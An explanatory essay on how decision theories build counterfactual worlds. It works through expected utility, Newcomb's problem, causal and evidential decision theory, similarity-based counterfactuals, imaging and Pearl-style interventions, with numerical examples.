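# Counterfactual worlds in decision theory: how they are built and where they break down

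## Why choosing requires imagining actions that are not taken

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among several options. To compare them, the agent has to consider what would happen under each, although she will take only one. Her conclusions about the others are therefore about events that never occur. A counterfactual world is a version of the real world that a reasoner imagines, altered so that the agent takes a different action. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways of building such worlds. The proposals mostly agree about easy cases, but each of them fails in some cases.

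### An umbrella and an exam

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. Her options are the things she can do, which are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. An outcome is a result she cares about, such as ending the walk wet. The outcome depends partly on the weather, which she does not control. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident she is that it will rain, and a utility is a number that measures how strongly she prefers an outcome.

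| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

Take: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Expected utility theory is the view that one should choose an option whose expected utility is highest, so she takes the umbrella. The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If being wet has a utility of 2, being encumbered 4 and walking free 8, she ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

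Suppose she goes by the first set of numbers and takes the umbrella. The figure of 4 then describes a walk that doesn't happen. If it rains, she would be right to say that she would have got soaked without the umbrella, but only because the rain would have fallen whatever she carried. The table is built on this assumption, since each column keeps the weather the same while the option changes.

An assumption of that kind can fail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. With invented numbers, let passing be worth 10 and the effort of studying subtract 1. Whether he passes or fails, he is then better off by 1 for not having studied. But if studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against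 0.3 × 10 = 3 for not studying. The student went wrong by holding the exam result fixed when he imagined not studying. The result depends on whether he studies, whereas the rain did not depend on what the walker chose.

In general form, the expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o if A) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. Much of the disagreement in decision theory is about what that supposition involves.

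### Possible worlds and three kinds of "if"

Philosophers use possible worlds to describe courses of events that never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* starts with a woman at her desk, then widens the situation to include the house, neighbourhood and city she is in, and so on until it includes every other situation. This largest situation is the actual world. Most people believe that things as a whole could have gone differently, and each complete way they could have done so is another possible world. Something is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them.

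The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds exist as literally as this one does. Stalnaker, in *Possible Worlds*, quotes his argument, which begins from the uncontroversial premise that things might have been otherwise. One can use possible worlds in decision theory without accepting Lewis's claim. For choosing, it matters more that a possible world is complete and consistent by definition, whereas the world someone imagines while deciding is a sketch. A person who imagines leaving her umbrella at home has settled one fact and has to fill in the others.

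People usually state what they find in such a sketch as a conditional, a sentence of the form "if A, then C", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. The meaning of "if" varies, which matters a good deal here.

The "if" of logic textbooks is the material conditional, which is false when its antecedent is true and its consequent false, and true otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) tests it on the warning "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", given to someone who then leaves the wire alone. Read as a material conditional, the warning is true because nobody touched the wire, and it would be true even if the wire were dead. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it makes the material conditional a very poor guide to action. Once a walker has taken her umbrella, "if I leave it, I get wet", "if I leave it, I stay dry"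 and "if I leave it, I win the lottery" are all true. The problem remains when she is unsure what she will do. If she thinks she is unlikely to do something, she must, on this reading, think it likely that if she does it, disaster follows, and also likely that if she does it, all will be well.

An indicative conditional concerns what is actually the case if its antecedent turns out to be true, while a counterfactual, which Lewis wrote A □→ C, concerns what would be the case if its antecedent were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, and it is correct because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and it is false if Oswald acted alone. A person who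 accepts the indicative holds fixed the fact that Kennedy died and asks who else could have killed him, but she sets that fact aside when assessing the counterfactual.

The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent may be true. A doctor can say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have just the symptoms he now has, and offer this as evidence that Jones did swallow it. Someone still deciding what to do is in a related position, because she does not yet know which antecedent her choice will make true.

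### Which facts to keep

People often use counterfactuals to talk about actions they did not take. Pruss (2001), in *The Actual and the Possible*, gives the example of someone who holds a glass and says that it would fall if he dropped it. The claim is uncontroversial, but explaining why it is true is surprisingly hard, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1947.

An unstruck match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only with oxygen in the room, a dry match head and not too much wind. Imagining the strike therefore requires keeping some actual facts. We cannot keep every fact except that nobody struck the match, because another actual fact is that it did not light. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking it. The natural way to define these is as the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, but that definition is circular because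 it relies on another counterfactual.

Most theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appeal to context to settle how a counterfactual world should be filled in. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, we can say that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a conversation about Caesar's brutality and the second in a conversation about his weapons. This looseness does little harm in conversation, but it causes more trouble when someone has to make a choice, because one way of filling in the world may favour an option that another way counts against.

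### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of that kind is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb thought it up, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asked his readers to imagine a being they trust almost completely to predict their choices.

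An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all of this.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
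|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the two original arguments. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to walk away rich, while people who take both tend to walk away poor, and it is better to be rich. The argument for taking both is that the opaque box is already full or empty, nothing the agent does now will change that, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in either case.

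Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an option by what it would cause. Its followers take both boxes, since the choice cannot affect what the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should judge an option by how good an outcome she can expect on learning that she takes it. On the usual reading, its followers take only the opaque box, since that choice is good news about what is inside. When a causal decision theorist imagines a world where she takes one box instead of two, she keeps the contents of the boxes as they are, while an evidential decision theorist lets the likely contents change with the choice she imagines.

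The usual reading, that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, is disputed. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her act could give her about the prediction, so EDT, like causal decision theory, leads her to take both boxes. Critics answered that some agents do not know themselves that well. Philosophers also disagree about which choice is rational. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, among others, defend taking one box, while causal decision theorists reply that the problem is set up to reward irrational people.

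The puzzle does not require a nearly infallible predictor; the one in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is right 90% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem needs only a worse option that is correlated with a good state of affairs but does not help cause it. Suppose that a medical condition causes both a taste for some pleasant habit and, separately, an illness, while the habit itself is harmless. Giving up the habit would be a good sign about one's health but would not improve it. Or suppose that two people who think exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet each can treat her own cooperation as strong evidence that the other is cooperating too.

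### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from two ideas it is easily confused with, fatalism and predictability. Fatalism is the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, the walker still stays dry because she took her umbrella. Determinism also differs from predictability, since chaotic systems can follow strict laws and still be impossible to forecast with limited knowledge, while parts of a world without strict laws can be easy to predict. Newcomb's predictor could therefore do well even if determinism is false.

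Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether our world is deterministic. If it is, the past and the laws fix that the walker takes her umbrella, so any consistent world in which she leaves it must differ from ours in its past or its laws. In many physical theories, the laws and the complete state of the world today fix both its past and its future. Under such laws, a world with one different choice today also differs from ours at every earlier moment.

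### What a counterfactual world alters and what it keeps

A counterfactual world matches the real one except for the action and whatever its builder decides would follow from it. We can therefore ask what the builder changed and what she held fixed. We should also ask whether the result is consistent, since a description that changes one fact but keeps all related facts the same may contradict itself.

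A natural rule is to hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally affect. Kment builds on this rule in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where an option's merit depends on how probable a good outcome is in worlds where the agent takes that option and the facts her decision does not causally affect are as they actually are. The rule holds the rain fixed and lets the exam result vary, as it should. But under determinism, it is not obvious that a consistent world can keep all the facts the rule requires.

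In most everyday choices, a rough picture of the action not taken is good enough. Someone imagining a walk without her umbrella does not need to know what would have had to be different that morning for her to forget it, because nothing she cares about on the walk depends on that. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommend the same option in such cases, because their expected utilities agree when the choice carries no information about the state of the world and the option and state together determine the outcome. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle which theory is right.

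Imagining an action that is not taken becomes difficult when the situation being imagined includes the agent, its causes or its predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted on a prediction of the choice that the agent now imagines making differently. In the medical example, the condition causes the habit that the patient imagines giving up.

An agent's presence in its own environment is enough to make choosing difficult, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he can run through the possible presses and pick the best. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment that she is trying to improve. Her action is one more fact about that environment, and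 she will take only one. The better she understands the environment, the closer she comes to knowing which action that will be, and then she has to work out the consequences of an action she knows she will not take. If Emmy is a computer program that can read its own source code, she may even be able to prove that she will not take it.

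## Choosing by the nearest possible world

Goodman needed another counterfactual to say which facts to keep when imagining that a match is struck. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis avoided this circularity by comparing whole worlds instead of sorting through facts one at a time. On their account, A □→ C is true if C is true at the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) most similar to the actual world. The match would have lit if struck because, in the worlds most like ours where someone strikes it, the room still has oxygen, the match head is still dry, and the match lights.

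This account explains why adding to an antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker would have won a race if she were an Olympic athlete. She would not have won if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, but she would have won if she were also racing snails. All three counterfactuals can be true because each antecedent has its own nearest worlds, and in the nearest worlds where she is an Olympic athlete, her legs aren't broken.

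Whether a counterfactual is true then depends heavily on what makes one world similar to another. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, considers how closely a world matches ours in particular facts and how well it conforms to our laws of nature. Stalnaker assumed that a single A-world is always nearest, while Lewis allowed several to be equally near and required C to be true at all of them for the counterfactual to be true. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, and both theories make every counterfactual that begins with A vacuously true.

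### Three rules for expected utility

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Stalnaker had the same idea, and the rule that came out of it is

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here P(o if A) in the general formula becomes P(A □→ O), the agent's probability that O would result if she did A, and V(O) is the utility of outcome O.

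Lewis's rule uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full specification of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her options. For the walker with the umbrella, one such hypothesis is that she would stay dry with it and get wet without it, and another is that she would stay dry either way. She doesn't know which is true because she doesn't know whether it will rain. The rule is

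EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(AK)

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, and V(AK) is the value of doing A if K is true. We can write evidential decision theory (EDT) in almost the same way, by replacing P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A. On Lewis's rule, each hypothesis keeps the probability it had before she supposed anything.

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce used a method called imaging. The agent begins with a probability for every possible world. To suppose that she does A, she moves the probability of each world to the A-world most like it, or shares it among several A-worlds. If Pᴬ stands for the probabilities she ends up with, the rule is

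EU(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

with the sum running over worlds W.

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow proves that these rules agree when there is always a fact about which outcome each option would produce and an outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Under these conditions, a dependency hypothesis is a list that pairs every option with one outcome. The probability that option A would lead to outcome O is the sum of the probabilities of all the lists that pair A with O. Stalnaker's rule and Lewis's rule therefore add up the same quantities, grouped differently. Imaging gives the same total because each world passes all of its probability to an A-world with the outcome that its list pairs with A.

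### A predictor who is right 99% of the time

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and count each dollar as one unit of value. Conditioning on a choice means treating it as something the agent has just learned. It gives these expected values:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

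EDT therefore recommends one box by a wide margin.

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) considers two dependency hypotheses, one on which the opaque box is full and one on which it is empty. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The predictor's 99% record may affect her confidence that the box is full, but p is the same in both lines, so the record doesn't change the comparison.

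### How conditioning and imaging move probability

A table of worlds shows where the two calculations differ. Suppose the agent thinks she is 80% likely to take both boxes, and the predictor is 99% accurate. The first column of numbers gives her probabilities, and the other columns show how they change when she supposes that she takes one box.

| World | Before supposing | Conditioning on one box | Imaging on one box |
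|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.198 | 0.99 | 0.206 |
| One box, empty | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.794 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.792 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning removes the worlds where she takes both boxes and scales up the rest in proportion. Since 0.198 is 99 times 0.002, a full box becomes 99 times as likely as an empty one. Imaging instead moves the probability of each world where she takes both boxes to the world where she takes one and the contents are the same. The probability of a full box is then 0.198 + 0.008 = 0.206, and that of an empty box is 0.002 + 0.792 = 0.794, the same as before she supposed anything. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $206,000, and taking both has an expected value of $207,000.

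The two ways of supposing correspond to the counterfactual and indicative conditionals about Oswald and Kennedy. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, use a similar pair. If we suppose President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, devastation follows. If we suppose he did in fact press it, something must have stopped the launch, since we know there was no nuclear war. Conditioning corresponds to the second kind of supposition, which is like adding new evidence to what we already know. Elstein and Williams argue that CDT uses the first kind and EDT the second, and that the two theories otherwise have the same form.

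Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* describes how an agent's confidence in counterfactuals about her own acts becomes equal to the corresponding evidential probability once she learns which act she has performed. In the table, the agent starts with a probability of 0.206 that she would get the million if she took one box. If she then learns that she is taking one box, the nearest world where she does so is the actual one. The counterfactual is then true exactly if the box is full, and her probability for that has risen to 0.99. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect CDT's advice, since she still thinks that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more. In a problem where the better option depends on p, the advice could change as she became surer of what she was going to do.

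### Two readings of "if you had taken one box"

The calculation for CDT assumed that the contents of the opaque box would be the same whichever choice the agent made. Ordinary English does not require this. Gallow imagines a perfect predictor and an agent who has taken both boxes and walked away with $1,000. Many people can hear each of these as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would have got $1,000,000.
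- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, so you would have got nothing.

The first is a backtracking counterfactual, one on which the past would have been different if the present were. Similarity alone does not tell us which to accept, because a world where the predictor is right again and a world where the box is still empty each resemble ours in a different respect.

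On the backtracking reading, the agent is certain that taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and that taking both would bring $1,000. Stalnaker's rule then recommends taking one box, as EDT does, although the formula is the same. CDT requires the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences.

It is doubtful that English counterfactuals usually work that way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man known to be obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who got up at 8 a.m. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10 the night before instead of midnight. The paper still allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that their conditionals do not backtrack. Brian Skyrms, another early causal decision theorist, thought ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous to start from. According to Gallow, Skyrms started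 instead from the factors outside the agent's influence and used them to define the counterfactuals he needed.

But if we define a counterfactual by stipulating what the choice influences, we can't then use the counterfactual to find out what the choice influences. Someone who suspects that her choice does affect the contents of the box can't use the formula to check. Lewis could not rely on stipulation, because he wanted to explain causal dependence through counterfactuals. He needed a measure of similarity that would favour the second reading without mentioning causation.

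### Whether there is a fact about what would happen

Stalnaker's rule works only if, for every option, there is some outcome that would result from it. Gallow calls this assumption counterfactual determinacy, and shows with a bet what goes wrong without it. For $100, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails, so you should obviously refuse. But suppose nothing settles how the coin would land if you took the bet. On Lewis's account, the nearest worlds where you bet might include some with heads and some with tails. "If you took the bet, you would lose $99" is then false, and so is "If you took the bet, you would lose $100". If you are certain of this, each gets a probability of zero:

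EU(bet) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0

Refusing is also worth $0, so the rule permits you to take the bet.

Stalnaker held that the statement "the coin would land heads or it would land tails" is always true, but that may not be enough to save the rule. On one way of handling indeterminacy, which Stalnaker himself used, the whole statement is true even though neither half is true. The rule needs a separate probability for each half, so each again gets a probability of zero.

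The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that most counterfactuals are false. For example, we would ordinarily say that a glass would fall if someone let go of it. But according to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that its particles would do something else and the glass would not fall. So the glass might not fall if someone let go of it, and if it might not, then it isn't true that it would. Nearly every everyday counterfactual leaves some such chance open, so nearly all of them are false, although it is often true that the consequent would be extremely probable. An agent who accepted Hájek's argument and used Stalnaker's rule would give a probability of about zero to almost every conditional in the sum, so taking the umbrella and leaving it would both be worth about nothing.

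Opponents can most easily resist the step from "it might not fall" to "it isn't true that it would". Some theorists treat these as equivalent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the equivalence is controversial. Someone might hold that the glass would fall and take "it might not" to mean only that she can't rule out the alternative. Another reply is that context lets us ignore remote possibilities, so in ordinary conversation it is true that the glass would fall. This second reply is less helpful in decision theory, because a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe can be a good reason to turn an option down, and a rule that ignored the chance would give the option the wrong value.

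Lewis did not think there was always a fact about which outcome would result, but he did think there was a fact about what the chances would be. He therefore built his dependency hypotheses out of counterfactuals about chances. "If you took the bet, the coin would have a 0.5 chance of landing heads" can be true even if nothing settles how it would land. The value of the bet is then

EU(bet) = 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50

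and the rule tells you to refuse. It deals with Hájek's glass in the same way. The chance of the glass falling would be very close to 1, so an agent who is thinking of letting go can give nearly all the weight to its breaking, and a minute weight to the alternative.

Lewis had misgivings about assuming that there is always a fact about the chances, and Joyce gave an example where there seems to be none. Suppose you were to have one more child than you ever actually have. Joyce asks what the chance is that she would grow up to be a dentist and answers, in a passage Gallow quotes, that the actual facts do not make any particular chance reasonable.

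For such cases Joyce used imaging and required only that the imaged probability fall within limits. The probability of C on the supposition of A must be at least the chance the agent expects C would have if she did A, and at most 1 minus the chance she expects not-C would have. When there is a fact about the chances, the two limits coincide and imaging gives the same number as Lewis's rule. With the unborn child, there are no chances to average, so the limits are 0 and 1, and the rule allows any probability that the child becomes a dentist. Joyce's rule is safer than Lewis's here because it doesn't assume a fact that may not exist, but a parent who needed a specific probability would have to get it from somewhere else.

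Elstein and Williams consider a repair that uses conditional chances, meaning the chance of one thing given another. If an agent knows that the objective chance of B given A is 0.8, then her probability for B should be 0.8 when she supposes, counterfactually, that A is true. If she is unsure of the chance, she should average over the values it might have:

P(B if A) = Σ x × P(Ch(B | A) = x)

Here Ch(B | A) is the chance of B conditional on A, and x ranges over its possible values. The formula uses this conditional chance rather than the chance B would have if she did A, so it needs no further counterfactual.

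The formula has a difficulty of its own when agents have information about the outcome of a chance event. Suppose a fair coin is in the air and an oracle you trust has told you it will land heads. The formula gives you a probability of 0.5 of winning a bet on heads, but you have reason to think you are almost sure to win. One solution is to make an exception for such information, which philosophers call inadmissible evidence. Gallow's proof that Lewis's rule and the imaging rule agree assumes that agents have no inadmissible evidence. Elstein and Williams reject the exception, because we also use counterfactual supposition to test ideas about the past. An investigator at the scene of an explosion may ask how likely an explosion would have been if a certain chemical had been present. She already knows that an explosion occurred, and the test works only if she sets that knowledge aside.

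### Hedden's case against causal decision theory

All of these rules can be stated with counterfactuals, which raises the question of what is causal about causal decision theory (CDT). In 2023, the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that "counterfactual decision theory", by which he mainly meant Stalnaker's rule, differs from CDT and is better. Gallow replies that it is the most popular version of CDT.

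In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock the first aside and break the window instead. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing subtracts 1. The window breaks whatever you do, so throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 10. But only throwing would cause the window to break, so if we credited each option only with the good results it causes, throwing would score 9 and doing nothing would score 0. Hedden accepts that under every existing version of CDT, you should not throw. He objects that these theories then depart from their guiding idea, which is to judge actions by how likely they are to cause good results.

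Gallow answers by separating two causal relations. Your throw would cause the breaking, and if you threw, it would be fair to blame you and expect you to repair the window. But your throw would have no causal influence, Gallow's term for the second relation, because the window would break whether or not you threw. Gallow argues that CDT has always been about influence, though he admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as if they meant the other relation, partly because philosophers had not yet carefully distinguished the two. His reply seems right about the theories, since their formulas never attribute to an act a result that would have happened anyway. Hedden's example does count against the usual short description of CDT, that an option should be judged by what it would cause.

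Another of Hedden's objections concerns acts that people value for their own sake. You have an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or stay home. You would enjoy the walk. You would also prefer cake to jello for dessert, but dinner is already made. No act causes itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT will overlook the value of the walk. Gallow works through Lewis's rule to show that CDT does count it. Suppose a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying home with cake 2, and staying home with jello 0, and that cake and jello are equally likely.

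Walk: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

Stay in: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The rule recommends the walk because V(AK) is the value of the act together with the dependency hypothesis, so it already includes whatever the agent likes about the act.

Hedden also suggests that a dependency hypothesis might include which act you perform, since your act does not causally depend on itself. A hypothesis on which you stay in would then contradict the supposition that you walk, and the rule could not assign a value to walking. Gallow replies that Lewis's hypotheses concern how other things depend on the choice, and that Lewis required each hypothesis to be compatible with every option. Hedden's remaining objection, which involves a bet on what the past and the laws of nature determine, challenges that requirement more strongly.

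Part of this dispute is about a name. Hedden regards Joyce's theory as a version of counterfactual decision theory and objects only to Joyce's calling it causal. Gallow explains that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce preferred "causal" to leave room for colleagues who analysed causal influence without counterfactuals. Hedden also disagrees with Lewis on substance. He favours the view that there is always a fact about which outcome would result, but thinks anyone who doubts this should also doubt that there is always a precise fact about the chances. If both doubts are right, Lewis's repair would fail along with Stalnaker's rule, leaving imaging as the version to use.

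## Setting the action by intervention on a causal graph

A causal decision theorist has to know what her action influences, whichever formula she uses, and comparing worlds for similarity is an uncertain way to find out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that starts from a diagram of causes instead. In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable, such as whether a person smokes, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete combination of values. A graph with its probabilities expresses a dependency hypothesis in Lewis's sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so causal decision theory (CDT) can use it directly.

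Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe how to work out from such a graph what would happen if an agent took an action. The procedure is to find the node that represents the action, cut the arrows leading into it, set its value to that action, and recalculate every node downstream. This is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(A). Nodes that are not downstream keep their probabilities.

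### A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer

Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, a medical analogue of Newcomb's problem, shows how intervening differs from conditioning. In its imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them a fatal cancer. The graph has arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from both smoking and cancer to the agent's utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose also, using probabilities invented for this example, that 20% of people have the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Among people without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer.

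If L is the lesion, S smoking and C cancer, the graph gives

P(L, S, C) = P(L) × P(S | L) × P(C | L)

and after an intervention that makes the agent smoke,

P(L, C | do(smoke)) = P(L) × P(C | L)

The intervention deletes the middle factor, which described the lesion's effect on smoking, while conditioning keeps it. Smokers with the lesion make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the population, and smokers without it make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so learning that someone smokes raises the probability of a lesion from 0.2 to 0.5.

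| | Lesion | Cancer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on smoking | 0.5 | 0.5 | $501,000 |
| Conditioning on not smoking | 0.06 | 0.15 | about $853,000 |
| do(smoke) | 0.2 | 0.26 | $741,000 |
| do(not smoke) | 0.2 | 0.26 | $740,000 |

Conditioning on the action favours giving up smoking, even though giving it up protects nobody in this world, whereas intervening on it favours smoking by the $1,000 that smoking is worth.

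The last two rows depend on the causal graph as well as the probabilities. The same probabilities would fit a graph in which smoking causes the lesion and the lesion causes cancer. On that graph, do(smoke) raises the probability of cancer to 0.5, and the agent should give up smoking. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the do-operation is undefined without a specified graph.

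In a graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. The intervention do(one box) cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her choice, so the probability that the box is full stays at p, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, as it did on Lewis's rule. The graph also rules out backtracking, because an intervention affects only what lies forward along the arrows.

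MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain how one could learn the conditional and interventional figures from data. For the conditional figures, it is enough to observe what similar agents do and how they fare. For the interventional figures, an experimenter would have to assign the agents' actions at random and, in Newcomb's problem, in a way the predictor could not foresee. An agent who evaluates her options by intervention therefore treats her own choice as if someone outside the situation had imposed it.

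### What the cut leaves behind

Cutting the arrows into the action changes nothing upstream of it. This causes no problem in the smoking example. A fifth of the people with the lesion don't smoke, so a world where someone has the lesion but doesn't smoke is ordinary.

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes both boxes, and that her character and prior brain state ensured she would. In the world that do(one box) describes, her character and prior brain state are the same, the predictor has forecast two boxes, and the opaque box is empty, but she takes only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in this world, a predictor she knows to be perfect has made a mistake.

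*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* makes the same point about someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma. In the altered world, he is still the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, when he "magically" cooperates. The essay still treats such worlds as useful approximations, because a consistent world would need changes far into the past, and we rarely have the information to work them out. The approximation usually gives the same answer as a consistent world would, except when a change it skips affects something that matters to the decision, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

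Causal decision theorists have a good reason to hold the past fixed. A sensible person at the edge of a cliff might reason that she would never jump without a parachute, so if she jumped, she would be wearing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show why an agent should not backtrack when she deliberates. It recommends that she pretend her will produces the act independently of her basic desires, and it reports Christopher Hitchcock's similar proposal that she pretend her act is free of causal influence. On this view, the oddity of the altered world is no objection, because the agent doesn't believe that world is actual and uses it only to isolate what her act contributes.

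The cliff example shows that an agent must hold some facts about the past fixed, but it is less clear that she must hold all of them. Nobody decided whether to give her a parachute by predicting whether she would jump, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box or leaves it empty based on a prediction of her choice. A causal decision theorist can reply that this difference doesn't matter, because the box is already full or empty when she chooses, just as she already has a parachute or doesn't.

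### Two identical programs

The disagreement is sharper when the other party is a copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic agents that know they run the same program. The agents cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. The table shows what one agent receives.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
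| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The two actions have no causal connection, so an intervention on one leaves the other as it was. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, then

Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Defecting comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is. But identical deterministic programs in identical situations do the same thing, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur. If p is 0.5, the calculation gives cooperating a value of 1 and defecting a value of 2, but an agent that cooperates actually gets 2 and one that defects gets 1.

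Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce all hold that defecting is still rational. They argue, as they do for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that a player should hold her twin's choice fixed when she compares her options, because her own choice cannot influence it. Joyce adds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not make her beliefs about her own acts match the evidence she had beforehand, so she can take each option seriously even if that evidence indicates which one she will choose.

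Soares and Fallenstein answer that causation is not the only connection that matters. It is logically impossible for one program to cooperate while its duplicate defects, and an intervention ignores that constraint. In a longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they accept the causal reasoning in a similar case. Someone who can rewrite one agent's program after the copying but before the agents act should make it defect, since the other program will not change with it. But someone writing the program that both agents will run should make it cooperate.

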